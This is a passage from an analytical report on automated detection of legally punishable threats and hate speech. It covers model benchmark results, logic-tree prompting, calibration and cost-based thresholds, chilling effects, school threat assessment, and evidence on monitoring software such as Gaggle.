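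GPT-5.5 improved greatly when the team gave it separate questions and retrieved examples, but the team changed both at once, so it is unclear which helped. Results from the four smaller models provide some evidence that each change helps. Examples raised their average macro F1 from 0.495 to 0.574, and moving from titles to separate questions raised it from 0.534 to 0.592. The choice of model mattered much more, with a difference of about 0.31 between the best and the worst.

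The best result with a retrieval-based prompt came from Gemma-4 26B, an open model from Google. The model flagged roughly 690 tweets, of which about 307 were punishable, and missed about 108 other punishable tweets. Even in their best configurations, the four open models missed 26% to 57% of the punishable tweets, which is one reason the team would leave the final decision to people.

Choosing similar examples made very little difference. Gemma-4 26B averaged 0.709 with the most similar tweets and 0.696 with random ones. A fixed set of eight examples scored higher than either, at 0.754. The team found that set by trying 30 random sets on 300 of the labelled tweets, so the score may be slightly too high, and it did not enter this version in the competition. Still, someone building such a system could reasonably test fixed sets of examples before building a retrieval program.

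The trained model in the last row matched Gemma-4 26B on macro F1 despite being far smaller, but it had the opposite balance of errors. Seven in ten of the tweets it flagged were punishable, but it missed more than half of all punishable tweets. Its macro F1 held up on the competition's hidden tweets, where it scored 0.74 and the prompted model scored 0.72.

These figures probably understate what models can do when prompted, because the team switched off their reasoning modes and accepted only "True" or "False" as an answer. The models therefore could not work through the scheme in writing first.

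### A logic tree with a model at the leaves

Von Cossel tested a method called Rulemapping, in which a lawyer draws the statute as a tree. Each leaf is a yes-or-no question, and the branches combine the answers with AND, OR and NOT. A language model answers each question, using short definitions the lawyer has taken from legal commentaries and rulings. Ordinary software then calculates the result, so the model cannot answer that an element is missing and still classify the post as illegal.

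For the main form of incitement to hatred in section 130 of the German Criminal Code, the tree amounts to this:

offence = attack AND suited to disturb the public peace AND protected target

"Attack" is true if the post incites hatred or calls for violent or arbitrary measures. "Protected target" is true if the post is aimed at a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, at a section of the population, or at an individual for belonging to one of these.

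Von Cossel works through the post mentioned earlier that calls for "German potatoes" to be wiped out. The call for violent measures makes "attack" true. "Protected target" is true on two grounds, because Germans are a national group and because ethnic Germans, at about 90% of residents, are a section of the population rather than all of it. The public-peace leaf is false because, in his reading, a majority does not face the realistic threat of exclusion that this element requires. All three leaves must be true for an offence under this provision, so the post is not one, and a reader who disagrees can see which leaf to dispute.

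He compared the tree with two kinds of prompt. The bare prompt contained only the question of whether a post was punishable under section 130(1). The detailed prompt contained the statute, the definitions, a description of how the elements fit together, and an instruction to go through them step by step before giving one answer. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

| Model | Logic tree | Detailed prompt | Bare prompt |
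|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

The tree roughly doubled precision for the first three models and kept their recall above 0.8. It helped DeepSeek V3 much less, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts when using it.

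The tree tends to trade recall for precision because it flags a post only if the model answers "yes" about every element. One wrong "no" is enough to miss a punishable post, while a lawful post is flagged only if the model wrongly answers "yes" about every element it lacks. If a model recognises each of three required elements 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will find about 86% of the offences (0.95³). At 80% per element, it will find about half. The same arithmetic would apply to the four questions in the true-threat specification above.

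According to von Cossel, models given only prompts drift from what is illegal under the statute towards what is offensive. Most of them flagged posts that denied the Holocaust, and sometimes posts that merely mentioned denial. The task covered only subsection 1 of section 130, while Germany punishes Holocaust denial under subsection 3. A prosecutor sorting posts might still find these flags useful, but the models misapplied the test they were supposed to apply.

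Readers have reason to discount the main results, because von Cossel lists the Rulemapping Group in Berlin as one of his two affiliations and ran the experiments on a proprietary commercial version of the method. However, he published the label each system gave to each post, so anyone who obtains the dataset can check his totals.

A bigger problem is the reference labels, which come from the two lay annotators of Zufall and colleagues' dataset. Von Cossel kept the 868 posts on which the two agreed and dropped the other 132, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Judging from his scores, roughly 80 of the 868 were labelled punishable. Zufall and colleagues counted 40 in the whole dataset after a legal expert had settled the annotators' disagreements. Because the two sets of labels differ considerably, comparing his results with the older F1 of 0.39 would not measure progress.

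The labels also leave out one element of von Cossel's tree. Zufall and colleagues did not ask about the public peace, because the EU standard makes that condition optional. Under their scheme, a call to wipe out a national group is punishable. A model that followed the tree perfectly on the potatoes post would therefore reach a different result from the rule behind the labels.

The results on the 102 posts labelled by a lawyer are more modest but more convincing. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine punishable posts and raised five false alarms, for a precision of 0.62. With the detailed prompt, it found all nine but raised 22 false alarms. Nine punishable posts are too few to measure recall, but the false alarms come from 93 lawful posts, and a drop from 22 to five is unlikely to be due to chance. From these counts, the kappa between the lawyer and GPT-4o with the tree is about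 0.70. The two lay annotators reached only 0.43 and 0.37 with a lawyer on a subset of about the same size.

A legal researcher with no special knowledge of section 130 wrote the tree in about three hours, then spent four or five hours refining it on some 50 other posts. Labelling thousands of posts for training would take much longer.

### Why legal detail helps in some studies and not in others

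The MUCnoHARM team found that more detailed legal instructions generally helped, but an earlier experiment on section 130 had found the opposite. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tested instructions ranging from the statute's title, through its full or simplified text, to a breakdown into subtasks. According to the MUCnoHARM team's summary, models did better with the more abstract instructions, but they barely matched laypeople who used the annotation scheme and fell well short of legal experts.

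One possible reason the results conflict is that some experiments make the model combine the elements itself. In von Cossel's test, GPT-4o's precision was 0.34 with the detailed prompt and 0.83 with the tree, though both contained the same legal material. Similarly, the average macro F1 of the smallest model in the MUCnoHARM tests fell from 0.579 with the titles to 0.545 with six questions in one prompt, then rose to 0.639 with separate calls. Gemma-4 26B did best with all six questions in one prompt, so a more capable model may not need the separation. This explanation doesn't fit the results of Ludwig and colleagues, who found that breaking the task into subtasks did not help, but they tested on only 150 posts, so a few changed answers could alter the ranking.

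Detailed instructions can also give a model the annotators' rules, which are not the same as the law. The MUCnoHARM prompts include the annotators' rule that a factual claim never counts as an offence, which nobody could guess from the titles. Some of GPT-5.5's false alarms may therefore have been sensible readings of the statute. Von Cossel's detailed prompt, by contrast, described a legal element that the labels don't reflect, so a model could score lower by following a more accurate statement of the law.

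How the prompt presents the law probably matters too. Korre and colleagues pasted the full text of the Greek, Italian or UK hate speech law into the prompt and measured how far a model's rating was from the experts' on a four-step scale. With twelve examples, adding the law reduced the average error of Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) from 0.93 to 0.73 steps for the UK and from 0.67 to 0.57 for Italy, but raised it from 0.87 to 0.91 for Greece. For Llama 3 without examples, adding the law helped only for the UK.

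Few of these scores were good. A program that rated every tweet "not prosecutable" would have been off by 0.68 steps on average under UK law, a smaller error than Qwen2 made when given the statute and twelve examples. The text of a statute leaves out the rulings and commentaries that a model would need to judge borderline posts.

A team choosing between these designs should use its own data to test at least a short prompt, a detailed prompt and separate questions. If the detailed versions do worse, it should check whether the instructions and the labels follow the same rule before attributing the errors to the model.

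### Do models follow the rule in front of them?

Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, take a written policy as input along with each message, so the operator can edit the policy without retraining the model. This would suit legal tests well, but only if the model's answer depends on the policy it is given.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote three rules, covering offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. Each model judged the same text under each rule separately. The informative texts are those for which two rules require different answers, because a model that reacts only to how bad a text sounds will get one answer wrong.

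When the intent rule and the instructions rule required different answers for a text, the models got both right in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. For example, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both rules. The same models had looked competent on the datasets' original labels, which combine different kinds of harm.

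GPT-4.1 scored each text in this experiment on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the labels used as correct answers. Five people checked a sample of 200 texts, and their majority agreed with the labels 84% of the time on intent and 98% on instructions. Some of the apparent failures on intent are therefore probably due to wrong labels, though hardly enough to explain scores as low as 6%. Zhang and colleagues did not test models built specifically to read policies, which may do better.

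Legal tests often require a model to answer separate questions about the same post. For the post "Somebody has to shoot Councillor Reed", a model should answer "yes" when asked whether the post calls for violence and "no" when asked whether the speaker expresses a plan to commit it. Anyone who wants to use a policy-reading classifier for legal labels should test it on such posts and count a post as correct only if both answers are right.

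Asking the model to explain its answer is a weaker check. Luo and colleagues also tested language models on their eleven definitions of hate speech. Korre and colleagues observe that those models scored well but that their explanations lacked coherent reasoning.

### Tests on threats

None of these experiments used American true-threat cases. The closest experiment is in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), where Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins trained three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to separate 915 threatening English texts from texts labelled as not hateful in other researchers' datasets. When the data included 5,000 non-threatening texts, the best F1 score was 0.84 or 0.90, depending on the source of those texts.

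These scores are much higher than the German ones, but the task is easier and the labels follow no legal test. The non-threatening texts are a broad sample of speech that isn't hateful, so they probably include few of the cases courts disagree about, such as jokes about shooting people, violent lyrics and angry political exaggeration. A model could do well on this data and still flag Robert Watts's remark about the President as a threat. Nguyen and colleagues also took the two classes partly from different collections, so a model may gain some accuracy by recognising the style of a collection.

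A proper evaluation would give a model the message and context from real rulings, ask about each legal element separately, and compare its answers with the courts'. Famous cases such as *Watts* and *Elonis* are unsuitable in their original form, because any large language model was probably trained on text about them and could repeat the outcome without applying the legal test. The evaluation would need rulings issued after the model's training data ends, or old cases with one decisive fact changed. For example, a tester could remove the laughter from *Watts*, or have the speaker show a listener his rifle. No court has ruled on the altered versions, so lawyers would have to supply the answers, and they would probably disagree on some of them.

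## What does a wrong flag cost, and where should the threshold be set?

Suppose a platform checks a million messages, of which 100 are true threats. Its classifier flags 90% of the true threats (its recall) and 1% of the harmless messages (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 true threats and 9,999 harmless messages. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, although the classifier labels 99% of all messages correctly.

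The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Published results usually look better than results in real use because researchers test on data with a much higher share of positive cases. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, the best retrieval-based prompt had a precision of 0.445 and a recall of 0.740 on tweets of which about 13% were punishable. Among 10,000 such tweets, about 1,300 would be punishable, and the model would find 962 of them. It would flag about 2,162 tweets in total, so about 1,200 of the 8,700 lawful tweets, or 14%, would be wrongly flagged.

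If only 1% of 10,000 tweets were punishable and the error rates stayed the same, the model would correctly flag 74 of the 100 punishable tweets and wrongly flag about 1,365 lawful ones, so its precision would fall to about 5%. The small model that the team trained on labelled tweets has a lower false-positive rate, about 2.7%. Its precision would be about 14%, but it would miss 57 of the 100 punishable tweets.

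The error rates would probably change too. The German tweets come from an extremist network where even lawful posts are often hostile, and a model should make fewer mistakes on everyday messages. An operator can measure its own error rates only by labelling a sample of its traffic.

### The cost rule

Whether 9,999 wrong flags are too many depends on what happens to the people who wrote those messages. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a true threat. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless message, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a true threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. It is therefore worth acting when

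(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a slightly more general version and points out that it can be best to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. A bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer would. The costs don't have to be in money, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. If the right decision also costs something, the operator has to subtract that cost from the cost of the wrong decision.

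The table applies the rule to three responses, using invented costs. One unit is the cost of having one person read one harmless message.

| Response | Cost of acting on a harmless message | Cost of not acting on a true threat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1 | 499 | 0.002 |
| Removal of the post | 50 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Police visit | 1,200 | 300 | 0.80 |

Reviewing a true threat could lead to both a removal (worth 200) and a police visit (worth 300), so failing to review it loses 499 after subtracting 1 for the review itself. The visit has the highest threshold because a mistaken one can end in an arrest, and because many people who make true threats have no plan to carry them out. Valuing a visit at 3,000 instead of 300 would lower that threshold to about 0.29. The rule can show that people disagree about the value of a visit, but it cannot settle which value is right.

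In the example with a million messages, a flagged message has on average a 0.9% chance of being a true threat. That is high enough to justify human review under these costs, but far too low for automatic removal or a police visit. At two minutes per review, reading all 10,089 flagged messages takes about 336 hours, or a little under four hours for each true threat found.

Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the true threats they see and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless messages. They would confirm 81 true threats and about 200 harmless messages, so 29% of the confirmed messages would be true threats. The platform could now remove the confirmed messages, but it would need more evidence, such as the sender's earlier messages, before calling the police. The share of true threats may be lower than 29%, because a joke that was misclassified as a threat is more likely than most to mislead a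 reviewer.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

An operator that uses all three responses needs three thresholds for one classifier. The thresholds make sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the messages with a score of 0.20 are true threats.

Language models' scores are often too extreme. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets and found all six overconfident. The models made very different mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

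Hu then corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a single number fitted on labelled data. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. No labels changed, because each label was the answer with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. At other thresholds, the correction can change decisions. If the fitted number is 3, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.61, and the message no longer qualifies for a police visit in the table above.

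Some classifiers produce scores that are hardly usable for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two models that screen chatbot answers, one of which writes out its reasoning before it decides. For that model, 99.8% of scores were practically zero or one, so its operator had almost no room to move the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The other model, which gives a score without reasoning first, was well calibrated. An accurate classifier can also be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers it tested, was also among those that more often made mistakes with over 90% confidence.

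Even a calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

When a classifier trained on a dataset that is half threats gives a message a score of 0.99, it is putting the odds that the message is a threat at 99 to 1. If only one in 10,000 new messages is a threat, the odds fall to about 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. This correction assumes that threats look the same in the training data as in the new messages, and that harmless messages do too, which is doubtful when the training data comes from extremists and the new messages come from a school.

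Low thresholds are also hard to check. If a score of 0.002 is accurate, only about 20 of every 10,000 messages with that score are true threats, so an operator has to label thousands of messages to verify the score.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates. They found that papers at three major machine learning conferences mostly evaluate classifiers at a single fixed threshold or only on the top-ranked cases. They recommend measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the message belongs to the category, 0 if not). A buyer who hasn't yet decided how to act on a flag would learn more from such a measure than from one F1 score.

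### People who stay silent

A rule against threats can also harm people who never write anything a classifier could flag, by deterring them from saying things the rule does not forbid. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

In the Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan gave three reasons why banning some speech can also deter lawful speech. A speaker may not know whether his words are legal, he may fear that a court will get it wrong, or he may want to avoid the expense of a court case, even one he would win. Requiring proof of recklessness reassures him that he won't go to prison for an honest misjudgement. Kagan admitted that the requirement will let some people who make true threats escape punishment when the state can't prove what they were thinking.

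This resembles raising a classifier's threshold. The Court accepted more misses to reduce wrongful convictions, partly because each wrongful conviction may also deter other people from speaking.

It is hard to say how many people keep quiet for fear of prosecution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent, in FindLaw's text of the opinions, calls the recklessness requirement a "buffer zone" around speech that needs no extra protection. She noted that many states had long used objective tests, yet Counterman struggled to name past prosecutions that had come close to punishing protected speech. Her point about prosecutions is reasonable, but people who keep quiet are never prosecuted, so court records would not show the deterrent effect even if it were large.

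The Supreme Court has no settled way of measuring how much a law chills speech. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, found the word "chill" in 110 of the 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment, but no test for how much chill makes a law unconstitutional. In 1972 the Court dismissed a lawsuit by people who said that army surveillance of lawful protest groups had deterred them from speaking. But in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities name their major donors to the state, even though the state kept the names secret. The 1972 ruling would make it harder for protesters to challenge a police classifier that reads their posts, unless they could point to some harm beyond being deterred from speaking.

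A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Counterman v. Colorado*, accepts the chilling-effect argument for threats but not for Counterman's case. Strangers can misunderstand a single remark, as they might have when the singer Adele laughingly told a concert audience that she would kill anyone who threw something at her. But nobody sends hundreds of messages by mistake to a stranger who keeps blocking him. The comment would therefore keep an objective test for stalking. It adds that Counterman's messages silenced the musician, Coles Whalen, and that the Court's doctrine doesn't count such lost speech because a private person caused the loss.

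The criticism seems right about Counterman, but repeated contact is not always so clearly worthless. A reporter may send many unwanted messages to a reluctant source, or a resident to a council member. An objective test for stalking would have to distinguish these senders from Counterman by what a reasonable recipient would feel.

### Does the argument apply to private filters?

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a platform can remove a post without proving anything about the writer's mental state. But a private filter can still lead people to censor themselves. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss, social exclusion and violence alongside legal penalties as consequences that may keep people quiet. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2021) traces chilling effects to uncertainty, including uncertainty about surveillance by companies, and argues that people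 respond mainly by conforming to what others consider acceptable. If so, a secret filter with unclear rules might lead users to express more conventional views as well as to post less.

Kagan's first two reasons apply to platforms, because users often don't know where a platform draws the line and have good reason to expect mistakes. The third is weak unless the platform also reports people to the police, because losing a post is much less serious than facing a criminal trial.

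Her remedy is harder to apply to a filter, which cannot establish what a writer knew. A platform can protect borderline speech in other ways, such as a higher threshold for removal, clear rules, and an appeal to a person. Whether these are adequate substitutes depends on why a speaker's mental state matters. *Free Speech and Speaker's Intent* (2015) argues that it matters to free speech only because punishing careless speakers would deter other speakers. On that view, any measure that prevents the same amount of deterrence is just as good. Kendrick (2014), in *Free Speech and Guilty Minds*, bases the mental-state requirement on the speaker's autonomy. A higher threshold would not satisfy that concern if the writer faced conviction, but removing a post passes much less judgement on its writer.

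Users also have little legal leverage. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, expects that when companies and their users disagree about speech, First Amendment rights will mostly benefit the companies. So in practice the platform decides how much weight to give its users' silence in C_FP.

### Who bears the wrong flags

Wrong flags affect some speakers more than others. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *Counterman* quotes an appeals judge's warning that people with fringe views "have more to fear" from an objective test, because their violent rhetoric is more likely to strike a reasonable person as threatening. Activists face a similar risk. *Core First Amendment Rights are Implicated in This Supreme Court Case* (Moraff, 2023), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes a Facebook comment on an activist's post about being choked by a sheriff's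 deputy. The comment said it was "time to strike back" and called for burning the man's house down. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, which cites an ACLU brief, the commenter went to jail. The words could be angry exaggeration or a real threat of arson, so the example doesn't show a definite error, but it does show how much is at stake in an ambiguous case.

The evidence on dialect is firmer, though it is old and concerns offensive language in general. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The models had learned this bias from annotators, who labelled a tweet offensive less often when told which dialect it was probably in. The gap may be larger or smaller for current language models, and it may also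 differ for threats.

An overall false-positive rate can hide such a gap. Suppose that speakers of one dialect write 10% of a million harmless messages, and that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is only 1.1%, but the dialect speakers receive 2,000 of the 11,000 wrong flags, or 18%, and each of their harmless messages is twice as likely as anyone else's to be sent to a reviewer or the police. An operator should measure the false-positive rate separately for each group it can identify, using harmless messages labelled by people who know the dialect.

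Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce wrong flags in both groups, but not necessarily the ratio between them. The classifier would also miss more threats against members of the same group. Better labels or more context could reduce wrong flags without causing it to miss more threats.

### What a missed threat costs

When a classifier misses a true threat, the person threatened bears the harm. Smolla's *Stalking, True Threats and the Evolving Meaning of Intent* cites estimates from a US stalking prevention centre that 13.5 million people are stalked in the US each year, and that nearly one in three women and one in six men are stalked at some point. About 11% of victims report that it lasted five years or more. Stalking includes following and spying as well as messages, so these figures do not count missed true threats, but they suggest that persistent unwanted contact is common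 enough to matter when setting C_FN.

Fear also makes targets withdraw from public life, as Whalen did. Moraff, who argued for a stricter mental-state requirement than the Court adopted, acknowledges that victims of online abuse often censor themselves. If a platform counts speakers' self-censorship among the harms of wrong flags, it should also count how often missed threats frighten targets into silence.

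But C_FN should include only harm that acting on the flag would have prevented. Colorado's stalking law is named after Yvonne Flores, a teaching assistant whose neighbour stalked her for two years. Police arrested him, and a court order described him as a credible threat to her. After his release on $2,500 bail, he waited in her driveway in July 2010 and shot her dead. The authorities already knew he was dangerous, so a more sensitive classifier would have given them no new information.

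When Whalen finally went to the police, she learned that they had arrested Counterman in 2002 and 2011 for threatening women, once with the words "I will rip your throat out on sight". Few of his messages to her would have justified a police visit on their own, but a reviewer who saw him open one new account after another to reach her could have stepped in years earlier. In cases like hers, each message may score too low by itself, so the platform should apply its review threshold to everything one person has sent another.

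## What have threat assessment and automated monitoring shown in practice?

A reviewer who reads everything one person has sent another and tries to work out where it is heading is doing part of what professionals call threat assessment. EdSurge's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024) cites a federal figure that 64% of American public schools had a threat assessment team in 2019–20. But schools use the term to mean different things, and their practice isn't always based on evidence, according to Dewey Cornell, the University of Virginia psychologist who developed one of the best-known sets of guidelines.

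### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment starts from a distinction between making a threat and posing one, which the Secret Service drew from its research on attackers. Whether someone has made a threat depends on what he said. He poses one if he is moving towards violence, for instance by getting a weapon, studying earlier attacks or telling a friend what he plans. Some people who make threats don't pose one, and others pose a threat without making one, like the 43 who attacked public figures without first threatening them directly.

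A private security firm's post, *1st Amendment Issues for Threat Management Teams to Consider*, has the same team decide both whether a person poses a threat and whether his statement was a true threat or protected speech. For the legal question, the firm recommends keeping any evidence that he knew how others would take his message, and recording any warning he received and how he responded. The post predates the *Counterman* ruling, but its advice is still useful because a warning that the speaker ignored is strong evidence of recklessness.

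The Secret Service has also studied 41 school attacks from 2008 to 2017 and 67 plots that were stopped. DEBH (2024), the emotional and behavioural health division of an American special-education association, summarises the results. Most of the attackers were white (63%) and male (83%), and their average age was 15, but the researchers found no profile that would identify an attacker. Many harmless teenagers fit that description, so assessors look at what a particular student is doing.

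*Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) describes Cornell's procedure for assessing threats in schools, which dates from 2001, after a series of school shootings in the 1990s. A school team first tries to establish whether a threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intent to harm anyone, and the student can usually resolve it by explaining and apologising. A substantive threat reflects an intent that outlasts the moment, so the team has to protect the target. If the team can't decide, it treats the threat as substantive. Threats to kill or use a weapon get a fuller evaluation.

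The legal test would classify some of the same students differently. Suppose a boy screams "I'll kill you" at a classmate to frighten him, then calms down within an hour. Cornell's team might well call the threat transient, but a court could still find it a true threat.

### What the studies of school teams measured

In *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, Cornell, Sheras and colleagues compared 280 public high schools in Virginia. Of these, 95 used the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines, 131 used locally developed procedures and 54 did no threat assessment. Schools using the guidelines averaged 10 long-term suspensions and the others 15, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for school size, students' backgrounds, neighbourhood crime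 and security measures. But the researchers did not decide which schools used the guidelines, and principals who adopted them may already have been reluctant to suspend students.

A later randomised trial dealt with that problem. The University of Virginia reports that students in the control group were almost three times as likely to be suspended for more than ten days. This is the best evidence for the guidelines, and keeping students in school is valuable in itself. But school staff decide whom to suspend, and the guidelines encourage them to resolve transient threats in other ways. The trial therefore shows that staff followed the advice, but not that fewer students got hurt.

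School shootings are too rare for a trial of realistic size to show that the guidelines prevent them. The National Institute of Justice describes a matched comparison of 260 Virginia schools that followed the guidelines with 267 that used a more general approach. If one school in 10,000 had a serious attack each year (an invented rate), there would be about one attack every 19 years across those 527 schools. The project was also meant to include a randomised trial of training, but its summary report, *Student Threat Assessment*, records that the team could not recruit enough schools and used a before-and-after comparison instead.

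Most of this research comes from the people who created the guidelines. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) discloses that Cornell is the guidelines' main developer, and *Overview of CSTAG for AERA SIG* (2025) adds that he has a financial interest in the training. A German study of a different model, NETWASS, covered 98 schools and 3,473 staff. *Protecting Educators*, a review of research on violence against teachers, reports that the programme made members of the schools' crisis teams feel safer but did not do so for staff in general.

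The largest set of figures comes from Florida, where researchers reviewed more than 23,000 student threat assessments from 2021–22. NCJA, a US criminal justice association, reports that students carried out about 6% of the threats and that fewer than 1% led to serious injury. Nine in ten students stayed at their schools. Cornell, a co-author, called these good results. They may be, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the other 94% of threats would not have been carried out even without an assessment.

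That uncertainty is a problem for anyone training a risk model on such records. Suppose 100 students make threats, 20 of them would attack if nobody intervened, and the team stops 15 of the 20. The records will show five students who attacked and 95 who didn't. A model trained on them would learn that 15 of the most dangerous students were safe, when in fact the team had stopped them. Legal labels don't have this problem, because preventing an attack doesn't change whether a student's words were a true threat when he sent them.

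Professionals who assess adults often use structured instruments, such as TRAP-18 for lone-actor terrorism and WAVR-21 for workplace violence. Both are designed to organise an expert's judgement, not to classify people by a cut-off score. TRAP-18 lists eight warning behaviours and ten longer-standing characteristics. A direct threat is only one of these 18 indicators, so even a perfect true-threat label would supply a small part of the assessment.

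Researchers can test the reliability of such an instrument by giving several assessors the same files. Predictive accuracy is much harder to establish. Samples usually contain dozens of cases, or a little over a hundred, and many studies start with people already known to have attacked. Investigators search an attacker's past far more thoroughly than anyone else's, so the files contain warning signs that nobody had noticed beforehand. An instrument can look very accurate on those files and do much worse on a live case where much of that information is missing.

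### What school monitoring software flags

Schools also buy software that reads what students write on school accounts and devices. Thousands of US districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which look for signs that students may hurt themselves or others. For *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework.

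By the district's own judgement, Gaggle's precision was a little over one-third. The alerts covered nudity and self-harm as well as violence, so its precision on threats alone could be much higher or lower. One student says Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and an entire photography class had to explain pictures that the software had wrongly flagged as nude. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

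A precision of one-third would be quite good if every alert went to a counsellor who could close it in five minutes, but in August 2023 an alert in Tennessee led to the arrest of a 13-year-old girl. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle picked up the message from the school's chat system, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, made her undergo a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

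Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, to catch problems before they become police matters, and that he wished it had treated the remark as "a teachable moment". He has a point, because people decided to arrest her. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. If a school applies such a law to everything the software flags, the threshold for an alert becomes the threshold for a police visit, even though a mistaken alert and a mistaken police visit do different amounts of harm. Under Cornell's guidelines, the staff would have read the thread and talked to her first.

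The same thing can happen outside school systems. A girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's own detection software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

Alerts about self-harm can also lead to involuntary hospitalisation. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, ended this way. We can't judge whether that rate is alarming without knowing how many of the 72 children were in real danger, which the figures don't show. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems says monitoring helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which is possible, since a third of 1,200 alerts is about 400.

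Outsiders can't check such claims. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which has brought a lawsuit over school surveillance, cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research has confirmed that the tools work. The institute adds that the industry usually hides data on how accurate its alerts are. Lawrence's figures became public only because the district had recorded its own judgments of the alerts and a reporter asked for them.

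Even those figures can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody counted the dangerous messages that Gaggle missed. The better way to estimate it is to start from incidents that the school learned about in some other way, such as a tip from a friend, and check whether the software had flagged the student's writing beforehand. That would leave out incidents nobody discovered, but it would at least give districts a figure to compare between products. Sampling unflagged messages at random would hardly help, because if staff read 1,000 and found nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size), or up to 3,000 missed messages in a million.

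Monitoring also puts students' privacy at risk, even when its flags are correct. Vancouver Public Schools in Washington State accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents in response to a records request. Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that the files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. Students in Lawrence have sued their district, alleging "drag-net searches and seizures" of their expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing, as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World.

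### Referring chatbot users to the police

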